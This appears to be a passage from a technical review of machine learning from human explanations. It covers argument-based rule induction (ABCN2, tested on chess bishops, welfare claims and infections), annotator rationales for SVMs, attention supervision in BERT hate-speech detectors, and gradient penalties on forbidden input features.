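In Možina's example, a rule covers 10 of 20 cases and classifies 8 of them correctly. Half of all the cases belong to the class it predicts. Its raw accuracy is 0.8 and its score is 7.7. With $\mu = 3$ and $\beta = 2$, a search through random rules would find a higher score about 9% of the time. A single rule chosen without a search has the same chance of scoring above 2.9, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 0.7.

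ABCN2 estimates $\mu$ and $\beta$ separately for each combination of rule length and number of conditions supplied by the expert. In a study of infections, for example, one rule predicts death for patients with a platelet count below 100 who cannot move about unaided. Six of the seven patients it covered had died. CN2 found both conditions by searching and corrected the probability of death from 0.86 to 0.47. ABCN2 got the platelet condition from a physician and corrected the probability to 0.67. The higher figure is reasonable if the physician was drawing on medical knowledge, but too high if she had noticed the pattern in these same patients.

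The correction is also useful when experts give no arguments. On 25 public data sets, it estimated rule accuracy significantly better than the standard adjustments did, though the rules were not significantly better at ranking cases. In *Extreme Value Correction*, Mozina, Demsar and colleagues (2019) later reported that combining rules using the corrected estimates produced more accurate classifiers.

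### Choosing which cases to ask about

No expert will explain thousands of cases, so the program picks the ones where an explanation should help most. *Fighting Knowledge Acquisition Bottleneck with Argument Based Machine Learning* (Možina, Guid and colleagues, 2008) tested this procedure on the "bad bishop" in chess. A bishop moves only on squares of one colour, and it is bad if its own pawns stand on that colour and block it. Strong players largely agree on the idea but struggle to define it. Two strong players who co-wrote the study judged the black bishop in 200 positions from real games and called 78 of the bishops bad. The program learned from half the positions, each described by about 100 numerical features from the chess engine Crafty.

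1. *Learn without arguments.* ABCN2 produced four rules that were right about 72% of the positions held back for testing.
2. *Find a critical example.* The program repeatedly trains on part of the learning data and predicts the rest, then selects the case with the largest average error. The first was a good bishop that the rules called bad.
3. *Ask why the case has its label.* The experts answered that pawns did not seriously restrict the bishop's movement. Crafty's mobility feature counted every piece as an obstacle, so the researchers programmed a new one that counted only pawns, and attached the argument "because mobility is high".
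4. *Relearn and look for a counterexample.* This is a case with the opposite label that the new rules predict worse than before because they apply the expert's argument to it. The program found a bad bishop with high mobility.
5. *Ask what separates the two cases.* The experts pointed to the second bishop's pawns, more of which stood on its own colour and some of which occupied the centre. The researchers added a feature for such pawns and extended the argument to "mobility is high and bad pawns are low".
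6. *Repeat.* With no more counterexamples to the argument, the program moved on to the next critical example.

The extended argument led to the rule that a bishop is not bad if its mobility is at least 4 and its bad-pawn score is at most 32. The experts had supplied the two features and their directions, and ABCN2 found the thresholds. The rule covered 39 of the 100 training positions without a mistake.

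After eight critical examples, seven arguments and five new features, accuracy on the test positions had risen to 95%. To test whether the new features alone explained the gain, the researchers gave them to plain CN2, a decision-tree learner and logistic regression. All three improved, but none did as well as ABCN2. Part of the gain therefore came from questions that prompted the experts to mention features missing from the data, which any learner could use. The same two people supplied the labels and the reasons, so the 95% measures agreement with them rather than with chess players in general.

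They had also tried writing the rules by hand, and those rules were right 56% of the time. Calling every bishop "not bad" would have scored about 61%. The experts described the work as slow and hard because a general rule has to take account of everything that might matter in any position. A reason for one verdict can leave most of that out. Možina (2018), in *Arguments in Interactive Machine Learning*, makes the same point about a physician who would find it very difficult to write down rules for diagnosing pneumonia but can easily explain why a particular patient has it. The physician's reason may hold only for some kinds of patient, and the learner can add the missing conditions from the data or produce a counterexample that brings them to mind. (An easy answer may still be a poor account of how the physician reached the diagnosis.)

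The questions sometimes fail to produce a usable feature. In one counterexample, a good bishop and the queen together threatened the enemy king. The experts could see why the bishop was good, but nobody could turn the reason into a practical feature, so the program showed them a different position.

Možina now recommends that the program choose typical misclassified cases as critical examples, such as those at the centre of a cluster, instead of the cases with the largest errors, which are often outliers that experts can't explain. Some errors turn out to be in the data. In a project on diagnosing tremor, a physician who was asked to justify one diagnosis noticed overlooked symptoms and changed the diagnosis.

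A more serious weakness is that the procedure has experts explain only the cases the model gets wrong. Možina acknowledges that it misses correct predictions made for unacceptable reasons, and had found no good way to select such cases. The procedure would probably have missed the asthma rule in the pneumonia data, because most of the patients with asthma survived, as the model predicted.

### Results in law and medicine

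The table compares ABCN2's accuracy before and after the experts gave their arguments. The chess result also reflects the five new features, and the credit result also reflects one new feature.

| Study | Cases | Explained cases | Without arguments | With arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad bishop | 200 | 7 | 72% | 95% |
| Welfare benefit | 2,400 | 7 | 99% | 99.8% |
| Japanese credit | 125 | 5 | 76% | 89% |
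| Heart disease | 462 | 10 | 71% | 75% |
| Infections | 298 | 32 | About 88% | About the same |

The welfare study has the smallest measurable gain in accuracy, but it shows most clearly how arguments affect the rules, because the correct rules were known. *Argument Based Machine Learning Applied to Law* (Možina, Žabkar and colleagues, 2006) used artificial records of pensioners claiming the cost of visiting a spouse in hospital. A claimant had to meet six conditions involving 12 features, and the records also contained 52 irrelevant features. Without arguments, the program learned six rules. Five were correct or nearly so, and one wrongly refused everybody over 89. The program still scored 99% on the test, even though it had also missed both rules about the distance to the hospital and nine of the ten combinations of missed contributions that disqualify a claimant.

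With seven arguments, the program dropped the false rule and learned both distance rules, though with a threshold of 735 instead of 750. The contribution rules improved but remained incomplete. The program never learned that men qualify at 65 and women at 60. Every man aged 60 to 64 in the training data also failed another condition, so leaving out the age rule caused no errors that would have prompted a request for an explanation. On new claims, the learned rules would approve payments to men of those ages who were not entitled to them.

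Welfare offices make many mistakes, so the researchers also replaced some of the training labels with random ones. With 20% replaced, ABCN2 classified 92.0% of the test cases correctly and CN2 88.7%. With 40% replaced, the figures were 85.0% and 83.3%. However, the explained cases kept their correct labels, and the researchers had chosen them using clean data. An office with unreliable records would have to choose which cases to explain from data that contained errors.

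The infection study used records of patients over 65 at a clinic in Ljubljana, about 11% of whom died within 30 days. A physician picked the cases to explain before any learning, and gave arguments for 32 of the 34 patients who died. This was much more work than giving the seven arguments in the chess and welfare studies, and the arguments did not noticeably improve accuracy. But ABCN2 produced significantly better probabilities than CN2 and three other learners, and was better at ranking patients by risk. Good probabilities and ranking matter more here than accuracy, because a model that predicted survival for everyone would be right 88.6% of the time.

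The physician could not say whether ABCN2's or CN2's rules were easier to understand. Možina suspects this was because she had given each patient many arguments with a single reason each, such as high age or low blood pressure. A rule only has to contain the reasons from one argument, so ABCN2 could satisfy the constraint with whichever one reason fit the data. An argument that combined several reasons would have constrained it more.

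In the credit study, the "expert" was a set of rules compiled from interviews at a Japanese lending company. Five arguments were enough for six of the seven learned rules to match the company's stated policy. The rise in accuracy is less certain, because it comes from classifying about five more people correctly in a test set of fewer than 40. Možina supplied the heart-disease arguments from general reading, and they helped ABCN2 a little. The same approach barely improved logistic regression, even with 20 arguments.

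Možina also tested worthless arguments by attaching random ones to between 2 and 20 cases in each of 25 data sets. Accuracy did not fall significantly, and Možina concludes that an expert's arguments are unlikely to do harm, since they should be better than random. This conclusion is too optimistic, because each case could have up to five random arguments and ABCN2 needed to use only one, so it could often avoid the worst. An expert may repeat the same mistaken belief in case after case, leaving the learner no alternative.

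### Later uses

Napierała and Stefanowski (2010), in *Argument Based Generalization of MODLEM Rule Induction Algorithm*, added arguments to another rule learner, MODLEM, and focused on data with a rare class. Few cases support the rules for such a class, so a learner can easily neglect those rules. The arguments improved recognition of the rare class without much loss on the common ones, which is consistent with the better risk estimates in the infection study.

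Guid, Pavlič and Možina (2019) used the questioning procedure for teaching. Their paper, *Automated Feedback Generation for Argument-Based Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, describes a tool in which students learn about financial statements by giving the arguments themselves and responding to counterexamples.

Dix and colleagues proposed a similar requirement for decision trees in 2025. Both versions depend on data with named features. When the chess experts gave a reason that Crafty's features did not cover, someone had to program a new feature, and Možina's 2018 account still assumes that an engineer will translate the expert's reasons for the learner.

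## Annotator rationales: highlighting the words that decided a label

Annotators can explain how they labeled a text by highlighting the words that decided the label. The learner already has those words as input, so, unlike in the chess study, nobody has to program new features. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, tried this on film reviews. They asked annotators to mark the words and phrases that would most encourage someone to see the film, or put them off it. Annotators could skim sections such as plot summaries, even if they missed a few phrases.

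### The contrast constraint

The model was a support vector machine (SVM), which gives every word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a review. It classifies the review as favourable if the total is positive and unfavourable if it is negative. Many sets of weights may separate the training reviews correctly, and the SVM picks the set that leaves the widest gap, or margin, between the two groups.

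Let $x_i$ list the words in review $i$ (1 for present, 0 for absent), let $y_i$ be its label (+1 or −1), and let $w$ be the weights. The SVM minimises

$$\tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\sum_i \xi_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,(w\cdot x_i) \ge 1-\xi_i,\quad \xi_i\ge 0.$$

The margin is $2/\lVert w\rVert$ wide, so smaller weights make it wider. The slack $\xi_i$ lets review $i$ fall short of the required score, with a penalty of $C$ per unit of shortfall.

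Zaidan and colleagues add one requirement for each highlight. They copy the review and delete the highlighted passage, which gives a contrast example $v_{ij}$. The copy has lost some of the evidence for the label, so the model should classify it less confidently than the original, by at least a margin $\mu$:

$$y_i\,(w\cdot x_i - w\cdot v_{ij}) \ge \mu\,(1-\xi_{ij}).$$

This slack has its own penalty, $C_{\text{contrast}}$, because highlights may be less reliable than labels. The words that remain in the copy cancel out on the left-hand side, leaving only the weights of the highlighted words that were deleted. In a favourable review, these weights must therefore add up to at least $\mu$. Dividing both sides by $\mu$ gives an ordinary SVM constraint on a review that contains only the deleted words, so existing software can handle it.

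Suppose the only training review is "dull plot but truly wonderful acting", which is favourable, and the annotator highlights "wonderful". Let $\mu$ be 0.5, and let $C$ be high enough that the review must score 1. (The example leaves out the SVM's constant term and the rescaling of reviews to a standard length.)

| Training | Weight of "wonderful" | Weight of each other word | Score of review | Score without "wonderful" |
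|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 0.17 | 0.17 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Highlight, no slack used | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Highlight, $C_{\text{contrast}} = 0.1$ | 0.33 | 0.13 | 1 | 0.67 |

Trained on the label alone, the SVM can't separate the words that made the review favourable from the rest, so it gives "dull" as much positive weight as "wonderful". More labelled reviews would eventually correct this, but the highlight moves the weights in the right direction after one review. In the last row, the penalty for slack is low enough that the SVM meets only two-thirds of the requirement.

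The constraint requires the highlighted words to influence the model's prediction but lets other words influence it too, so an annotator who overlooks a relevant phrase does little harm.

### Accuracy and annotation time

The experiment used 2,000 reviews, half of them favourable, and 17,744 word and punctuation features. One of the researchers highlighted passages in 1,800 reviews, between eight and nine per review on average, and the other 200 reviews were the test set. After training on 1,600 reviews, the SVM classified 88.5% of the test reviews correctly without highlights and 92.2% with them, about a third fewer errors. With highlights on half of the training reviews, it reached 91.7%.

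The unmarked text was also useful. An SVM trained only on the highlighted passages did worse than one trained on reviews with those passages removed, and both did worse than one trained on the full reviews.

Zaidan and colleagues timed four annotators to measure how much work highlighting added. Three took 1.6 to 2.4 times as long to label and highlight a review as to label it alone, and the fourth took 4.5 times as long. The extra time was usually modest because annotators have to read the review and find evidence for the label anyway.

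If highlighting doubles the time per review, labeling and highlighting 800 reviews takes about as long as only labeling 1,600. Accuracy was 89.3% with the 800 highlighted reviews and 88.5% with the 1,600 labeled ones, a difference of fewer than two reviews in the test set. Highlighting only half of the 800 gave 89.2% in about three-quarters of the time. So highlighting was at least a reasonable use of an annotator's time here, and it is more attractive when there are no more documents to label.

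Annotators averaged between 5 and 11 highlighted passages per review. Between 76% and 91% of each person's highlights overlapped with someone else's, though a single shared word could count as an overlap. In four cases, one annotator cited a passage for a favourable verdict and another cited part of it for an unfavourable one. In *Modeling Annotators*, Zaidan and Eisner (2008) dealt with such differences by modelling how each annotator chooses what to highlight, and significantly improved accuracy for every annotator.

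A later paper, *Automatically Generating Annotator Rationales to Improve Sentiment Classification* (2010), found that highlights produced by a program helped just as much as those made by people, which raises doubts about how much of the benefit depended on human reasons. Perhaps the benefit came mainly from marking the passages that expressed an opinion, which a program could also do.

### Supervising attention

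A neural language model has no single weight for "wonderful" that a constraint could raise. Many of the later studies use BERT, a model Google released in 2018. It first learns to predict missing words in a large body of text, and a developer then trains it further on a labelled task. BERT splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them in 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads. The heads set how much the representation of each token draws on every other token. To classify a text, BERT uses the representation of a special token at the start. Researchers often treat the attention scores from this token to the words as the model's explanation.

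Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, train these scores to match highlights. Let $a_i$ be the share of attention on token $i$, and let $r_i$ be 1 if at least half of the annotators who gave highlights marked that token and 0 otherwise. For a text of $L$ tokens, the loss is

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{label}} + \alpha\,\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}(a_i-r_i)^2,$$

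where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the supervision. If the annotators mark "truly wonderful" in the six-word review, equal attention to every word gives a mean squared difference of 0.25. Putting half the attention on each marked word lowers it to 0.083, the minimum, because the shares must add up to 1.

The same approach works with other attribution scores. *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations* (Hartmann and Sonntag, 2022) describes a general loss that measures the distance between the highlights and the scores from any attribution method, including the gradients that Ross and colleagues used.

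Attention supervision is stricter than the contrast constraint in one respect. Its target for every unmarked word is zero, so the model is trained to ignore any word the annotator omits. But the model can satisfy it more easily without changing its decisions. Eilertsen and colleagues supervise one of BERT's 144 attention heads in their main experiments, and information about unmarked words can still reach the classifier through the other 143.

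### Measuring plausibility and faithfulness

An explanation's agreement with people's highlights (plausibility) and its accuracy about the model (faithfulness) require separate tests. Suppose people mark "truly wonderful" in the six-word review, and the model's three highest-scoring words are "plot", "wonderful" and "acting". The model gives the full review a 0.90 probability of being favourable. The probability falls to 0.60 when those three words are removed and to 0.85 when only those three are kept.

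| Measure | Property | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token F1 | Plausibility | Twice the shared words, divided by the two word counts added together | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| Intersection over union | Plausibility | Shared words, divided by words that either side marked | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| Comprehensiveness | Faithfulness | Drop in probability after deleting the model's words | 0.30 |
| Sufficiency | Faithfulness | Drop in probability after keeping only the model's words | 0.05 |

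High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are better. In this example, the explanation is fairly faithful but not very plausible. Studies often report an "IoU F1", which counts an explanation as a match only if its intersection over union reaches a threshold, usually 0.5.

The faithfulness tests can mislead because a review with most of its words missing is unlike the training data, and the model's output may change for that reason alone. Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, found that a test's result can depend on whether the researcher deletes the words or replaces them with a mask token.

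### Which highlights are worth learning from

Carton and colleagues studied three reading tasks in which BERT had to judge whether a passage supported a statement or an answer. In one, MultiRC, people had marked the sentences needed to answer each question. BERT was right 68% of the time when it read the whole passage and 74% when it read only the marked text. This advantage lasted until the researchers had removed about 40% of the marked words. Removing marked words hurt accuracy much more than adding the same number of irrelevant ones. But some of the marking was harmful. BERT got about a quarter of the cases wrong when it read only the marked text, and it would have answered 27% of those correctly from the full passage.

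At test time there are no human highlights, so the model has to find the important words itself. Carton and colleagues trained one copy of BERT to select words and another to answer using only the selection. Training the selector to match the human highlights word for word reduced accuracy on two of the tasks compared with ordinary BERT:

| Task | Ordinary BERT | Plain highlight training | Best variant |
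|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 68.1% | 67.0% | 71.2% |
| FEVER | 90.2% | 90.7% | 91.5% |
| E-SNLI | 89.7% | 87.8% | 90.1% |

The best variants all tag words as important or unimportant instead of hiding the unimportant ones, so the second copy still receives the words the selector missed. Two also penalise missed words more heavily than extra ones, and two select whole sentences. The gain on E-SNLI was not statistically significant, and picking the best of 36 or 72 variants for each task probably makes the gains look somewhat larger than they are. Ignoring the harmful highlights during training either made no difference to accuracy or reduced it, possibly because it left fewer examples to learn from.

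In Hase and Bansal's general account of when explanations help, the main condition is that the model can infer relevant information better from a case and its explanation together than from the case alone. This could explain why the SVM gained more than BERT usually did. The SVM began with no knowledge of English, so a highlight on "wonderful" gave it new information. BERT had already learned a good deal about such words before training on labelled reviews.

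They tested this with an artificial task in which the label depended on which of two numbers appeared more often in a sequence. Letting the model look up explanations of earlier cases, which listed the numbers that might matter, raised its accuracy from below 65% to above 95%. Looking up written explanations made no significant difference on three real datasets. In one of those datasets, doubling the labelled examples from 5,000 to 10,000 raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points.

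In another version of the artificial task, a second pair of numbers always gave the same answer as the correct pair during training. Explanations identifying the correct pair did not lead the model to rely on it over the other pair. The explanations were extra numbers in the input, and the model had to learn their meaning from the labels. A contrast constraint avoids this problem because the designer decides what a highlight means and writes that into the loss.

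These results come from 2018 and 2019 models. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues later found in *Can language models learn from explanations in context?* (2022) that explanations in the prompt could help on challenging tasks, but only with large models. Users can now give a large model a reason in a sentence without retraining it, so highlights are less necessary for instructing it.

Highlights might still help a model avoid a confound, which would improve its accuracy mainly on data from outside the training domain. Hartmann and Sonntag list better performance on such data among the reported benefits of human explanations. But they found almost no studies that compared methods, so it is unclear which kind of supervision does this most reliably. They also warn that explaining a label takes deeper knowledge than assigning it, so a correct label does not guarantee a valid highlight.

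### Hate-speech detection

Recent work on highlights has concentrated on hate speech, where a platform may have to justify removing a post. Eilertsen and colleagues (AAAI 2026) used two datasets. HateXplain has about 20,000 English posts labelled as normal, offensive or hate speech, and HateBRXplain has 7,000 Portuguese comments on Brazilian politicians' Instagram accounts, labelled as offensive or not. The table shows their results as they increased $\alpha$. The last column measures how well the model separates toxic from normal posts among those that mention an identity group, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

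| Language | $\alpha$ | Accuracy | Token F1 | Identity-group score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 68.4% | 0.12 | 0.72 |
| English | 10 | 69.5% | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| English | 100 | 70.0% | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Portuguese | 0 | 90.3% | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Portuguese | 10 | 90.4% | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Portuguese | 100 | 90.4% | 0.77 | 0.85 |

Agreement with the highlights rose sharply, but accuracy hardly changed. English accuracy varied between 67% and 70% across all settings, with no clear trend. One likely reason is that the models were already using many of the words annotators highlighted. When SHAP, a method that estimates each word's contribution to the output, was applied to a Portuguese model trained without highlights, its overlap with the highlights had an IoU F1 of 0.66, compared with 0.72 for supervised attention. The zero in the table therefore reflects which words one attention head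 focused on before supervision, more than which words the model relied on.

The supervised attention was not clearly more faithful either. In English, its comprehensiveness (how much the output changed when the words it picked out were deleted) was 0.42, against 0.45 for ordinary BERT's attention, though its sufficiency was better. In Portuguese, its comprehensiveness was 0.45, against 0.85 for SHAP on the ordinary model.

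Fairness was stable in English, but in Portuguese the identity-group score fell from 0.90 to 0.85 as supervision increased. Eilertsen and colleagues describe fairness as stable in both languages, but their discussion of the Portuguese results cites the English figures. They also report that English accuracy rose to 81% after they removed 335 test posts whose labels two researchers judged problematic. This increase is weak evidence about the method, because the researchers reviewed only posts that the model had got wrong.

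The pattern is similar when experts highlight moral language. In *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales*, Vargas, Trager and colleagues (2026) had two experts mark the words in the Portuguese comments that expressed values such as fairness or loyalty. Training attention on these words raised token F1 by 5 points and accuracy by 0.04 points. Comprehensiveness fell slightly, sufficiency improved slightly, and fairness stayed about the same.

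Some studies report that training on human highlights improves classification. *Human-Aligned Rationale Learning for Explainable Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) trained several kinds of attribution to match human highlights on HateXplain and raised F1 on the labels from 0.82 to as much as 0.84. The model with supervised attention also produced fewer false alarms on posts that mentioned identity groups, though not for every group. Attention agreed best with the human highlights, but deleting the words chosen by integrated gradients, another attribution method, changed the predictions most. The paper also reports gains on a second dataset, BullySent, but these are hard to interpret because it says that BullySent has no human highlights, yet reports how well the models matched them. *X-MuTeST* (Rehman, Kasu and colleagues, 2026) reports improvements from human highlights in Hindi, Telugu and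 English.

All of these methods require choosing whose highlights to use. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that the average overlap between annotators' highlights (intersection over union) was only 0.35 in HateXplain, compared with 0.67 between the two experts who annotated the Portuguese comments. Because a majority vote discards much of this variation, they tried training attention on the share of annotators who marked each word, along with the share who chose each label. In English, one such version raised token F1 from 0.65 to 0.68, while accuracy fell from 69.6% to 68.4%. In Portuguese, token F1 fell from 0.75 to 0.66 and accuracy rose from 90.4% to 90.9%. These are single training runs, so the changes in accuracy may be noise, but closer agreement with the highlights did not come with better classification in either language.

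## Right for the right reasons: penalising a network for using forbidden features

Training attention on human highlights made models' explanations look more like people's but barely changed the models' answers. In Ross and colleagues' method, an expert marks the features that should not affect the answer, such as a hospital's tag in the corner of a chest X-ray, and training penalises the network for responding to them. They measure this response with the gradient of the network's output with respect to its input. A network can work around one supervised attention head, but its output can't depend on a feature unless the gradient for that feature is non-zero for some input.

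### What the input gradient measures

Suppose a network takes features $x_1, \dots, x_D$ and outputs a probability $\hat y$. Its input gradient is the list of slopes $\partial\hat y/\partial x_1, \dots, \partial\hat y/\partial x_D$. If the slope for body temperature is 0.03 per degree, raising the temperature input by 0.1 degrees raises the predicted probability by about 0.003. Software for training neural networks already calculates how the loss changes with each weight, and can calculate how the output changes with each input in the same way.

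The gradient is a local explanation, because it describes the network only near one case. It also depends on how confident the network is. In a two-class model that converts a weighted sum of features into a probability $p$, the slope of the probability for a feature with a weight of 2 is $2p(1-p)$. This is 0.5 when $p$ is 0.5 but only about 0.02 when $p$ is 0.99, because the probability has almost no room to rise. The feature appears to matter about 25 times less, although its weight is the same.

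A penalty on this slope would therefore have little effect on confident predictions. Ross and colleagues got the best results by penalising the slope of the log probabilities, added up over the classes. In the two-class model, that slope is $2(1-2p)$:

| Probability $p$ | Slope of the probability | Slope of the summed log probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.18 | −1.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | −1.96 |

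The summed version can't detect the use of forbidden features where the two classes are equally likely, because their slopes cancel out. But training moves most cases away from that point.

Gradients are also quick to compute. LIME, a popular alternative, explains a prediction by altering the input many times and fitting a simple model to the results. It mostly picked out the same features as the gradient, but on a laptop it took about 1.5 seconds to explain one image of a digit, while the gradient took less than a ten-thousandth of a second. Speed matters because training needs a fresh explanation of every marked case on each pass through the data.

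### The loss, term by term

The expert's marks form a table $A$ with a row for each case and a column for each feature. The entry $A_{nd}$ is 1 if feature $d$ should be irrelevant in case $n$, and 0 otherwise. Let $\hat y_{nk}$ be the probability that the network gives class $k$ in case $n$, and let $s_{nd}$ be the slope of the summed log probabilities with respect to feature $d$. Training minimises

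$$-\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log\hat y_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1\sum_{n,d} A_{nd}\,s_{nd}^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2.$$

- *Right answers.* The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss. Here $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, so the loss grows as the network gives the correct class a lower probability.
- *Right reasons.* The second term adds the squared slope for every marked feature. Unmarked features contribute nothing, and $\lambda_1$ sets the strength of the penalty.
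- *Regular.* The third term, known as weight decay, keeps the network's weights $\theta_i$ small, which makes its output change more smoothly.

The recruiter example in the opening section used a simple version of the second term. The slope of the recruiter's linear score with respect to publications is the weight $w_2$, so penalising the squared slope gives $\lambda w_2^2$.

The expert could instead mark the relevant features, and training could enlarge their gradients. Ross and colleagues decided against this because nobody knows in advance how large those gradients should be, and because even a crucial feature should often have a small gradient in a case far from the decision boundary. For an irrelevant feature, a gradient of zero is a sensible target in every case.

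The mask need not be exact, because the constraint is soft. If the marked area includes part of a lesion, the network can still use those pixels when they improve its answers enough to outweigh the penalty. Each case has its own row in the table, so the expert can forbid a feature in one case and allow it in another. The expert need not mark every case, because blank rows have no effect on the second term.

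However, a mask can't specify whether a feature should raise or lower a prediction. The doctor in the pneumonia example could use one to stop a network treating asthma as a sign of low risk, but not to teach it that asthma raises the risk. Ross and colleagues left constraints on the direction of a feature's effect to future work.

### Experiments with planted confounds

Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on data with confounds they had planted themselves, using a small network with two hidden layers.

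Decoy MNIST is a set of handwritten digits with a grey square added to a random corner of each image. In the training images, the shade of the square depends on the digit, from white for 0 to nearly black for 9. In the test images, the shade is random. A network trained on labels alone reached 99.6% accuracy on the training images but 55% on the test images. When the squares were marked as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level the same network reached on ordinary digits.

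Iris-Cancer joins two unrelated datasets, so that each of its 100 cases has 30 measurements of a breast tumour and 4 measurements of an iris flower. The flower's species always matches the tumour's class. The network classified 92% of test cases correctly, but only 81% after the researchers removed the flower measurements. A network trained with those measurements marked as irrelevant did almost equally well with and without them.

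These experiments show that the penalty can change what a network relies on, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The researchers knew about the confound, and their masks covered it exactly in every training case. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (Tao and Shokri, 2025) points out that it would be simpler in that situation to delete the confound and train on clean data. The penalty is more useful if the mask is rough, or if the expert has marked only some of the cases.

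In the coloured images from the opening section, penalising the corners made the network switch from the corner rule to the rule about the top-middle pixels. This required marks on about 1,000 images, or 5% of the dataset, but only 50 images if every training batch included marked ones. At intermediate penalty strengths, the network used a mixture of the two rules.

On the same images, a mask could greatly reduce the number of labels needed. With every pixel except the corners marked as irrelevant, the network reached 95% accuracy after fewer than 100 examples. With labels alone, it needed almost 10,000. A mask that ruled out the top-middle rule also helped, as did one that ruled out everything but that rule. But marking only the corners as irrelevant lowered accuracy until the training set was fairly large. Ross and colleagues suggest that forbidding the corner rule slowed learning because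 the top-middle rule is harder to learn, since four corners can match in only four ways but three pixels can have different colours in 24 ways.

### Choosing the strength of the penalty

Developers usually choose a setting like $\lambda_1$ by trying several values and keeping the one with the highest accuracy on validation data, a set of labelled cases held back from training. This fails if the validation data contain the same confound as the training data. On digits with informative grey squares, a network that uses the squares will do better than one that uses only the digits, so the highest validation accuracy would come from applying no penalty.

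Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the "right answers" and "right reasons" terms are about equal. In their tests, being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but a much stronger penalty outweighed the labels and left the network guessing. The rule gave a value of 1,000 in most of their experiments. Tao and Shokri applied it to other images and got 0.001, so a value that works for one network and dataset can't be assumed to work for another.

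This is a rule of thumb, and Ross and colleagues could check it only because they had test data in which the confound no longer predicted the label. A developer with even a small sample of such data could use it to choose the penalty's strength directly.

### Searching for other rules without a mask

Sometimes nobody knows which features to forbid. For these cases, Ross and colleagues propose a search that produces several accurate networks with different reasons, from which an expert can choose:

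1. Train a network with a blank mask.
2. In each case, mark the features with the largest gradients, usually those at least two-thirds as large as the maximum.
3. Train a new network with a penalty on the marked features.
4. Add the new network's largest gradients to the mask and repeat, until accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing.

On the coloured images, the first network used the corner rule, the second used the top-middle rule, and the third could only guess. The program was given no information about the confounds in Decoy MNIST and Iris-Cancer. On Decoy MNIST, the second network already matched the accuracy on ordinary digits, though some later networks went back to using the grey squares. On Iris-Cancer, later networks did worse on the training data but better on test data that lacked the flower measurements.

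The search found these confounds early because the first network relied on them heavily. In *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018), Ross describes a simple dataset on which the search fails. Each case has two features, both positive in one class and both negative in the other, so either feature alone can classify every case. The first network uses both features, so the program forbids both in every case. The next network has no features left to use, and the search never finds the two rules that each use only one feature. Ross suggests training all the networks at the same time instead.

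An expert must still judge the results. When the researchers tried the search on messages from online discussion groups about atheism and Christianity, each new network relied on different words. Most of the words seemed reasonable, but accuracy on test messages was unstable.

### How many labels an explanation can save

Pukdee and colleagues' theory helps explain when such penalties reduce the number of labels needed. In their terms, the explanation $g(h, x)$ is the input gradient of model $h$ at case $x$, and the constraint set $C(x)$ contains every gradient that is zero for the marked features. Their definition also covers the direction of a feature's effect, so the doctor's statement that asthma raises the risk becomes the set of gradients with a positive entry for asthma.

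A function $\phi(h, x)$ measures how badly a model $h$ breaks the constraint in a case $x$, and is zero if the model satisfies it. The squared gradients in Ross and colleagues' loss are one example. The tolerance $\tau$ allows for explanations that even the best model would not satisfy exactly.

The expert explains only $k$ cases, so a model could satisfy the constraint there and break it elsewhere. With high probability, the average violation over all cases exceeds the average over the explained ones by no more than

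$$\varepsilon_k = 2R_k(\mathcal{G}) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2k}},$$

where $R_k(\mathcal{G})$ measures how flexibly the violations can vary across the candidate models. Both terms typically shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$, so halving the allowance takes four times as many explained cases. This reasoning also requires the constraints on different cases to follow some common pattern. If the expert's reason for one case had no connection with the reasons for others, explaining more cases would reveal nothing about the rest.

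Linear models show how much a constraint could save. Their input gradient is the same everywhere and equals their weights. Suppose the cases are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions, and the weights have a total length of at most $B$. The guarantee described in the opening section includes a term $R_n$, which measures how well the candidate models could fit $n$ random labels. Without an explanation, this term is at most $B/\sqrt{n}$. If the expert gives the direction of the correct weights to within an angle $\tau$, the limit becomes

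$$R_n \le \frac{B}{\sqrt n}\left(p\sin\tau + \frac{1-p}{2}\right), \qquad p = \mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{\sqrt d\,\sin\tau}{\sqrt 2}\right),$$

where erf is the error function used with the normal distribution. For 100 dimensions and an angle of 0.1 radians, $\sin\tau$ is 0.0998 and $p$ is about 0.68. The factor in brackets is then $0.068 + 0.159$, or about 0.227. Since the limit falls with the square root of $n$, the constrained model reaches the same value with $0.227^2$, or about 0.052, times as many labels. That is about 19 times fewer.

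This compares upper limits on one term, so it doesn't predict how many labels a real project would save. It also assumes that an expert can state the proportions of 100 weights to within an angle of 0.1 radians, or less than six degrees, which would almost specify the model. A list of forbidden features is easier to provide. By the standard bound for linear models, an expert who ruled out 90 of the 100 features would reduce the number of labels needed by a factor of ten, without having to describe the weights of the other ten.

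The requirement is stricter for neural networks. For a network with one hidden layer, Pukdee and colleagues' bound improves on the standard one only if the permitted error in the gradient is smaller than two-thirds of the average weight per hidden unit.

### When a constraint does more harm than good

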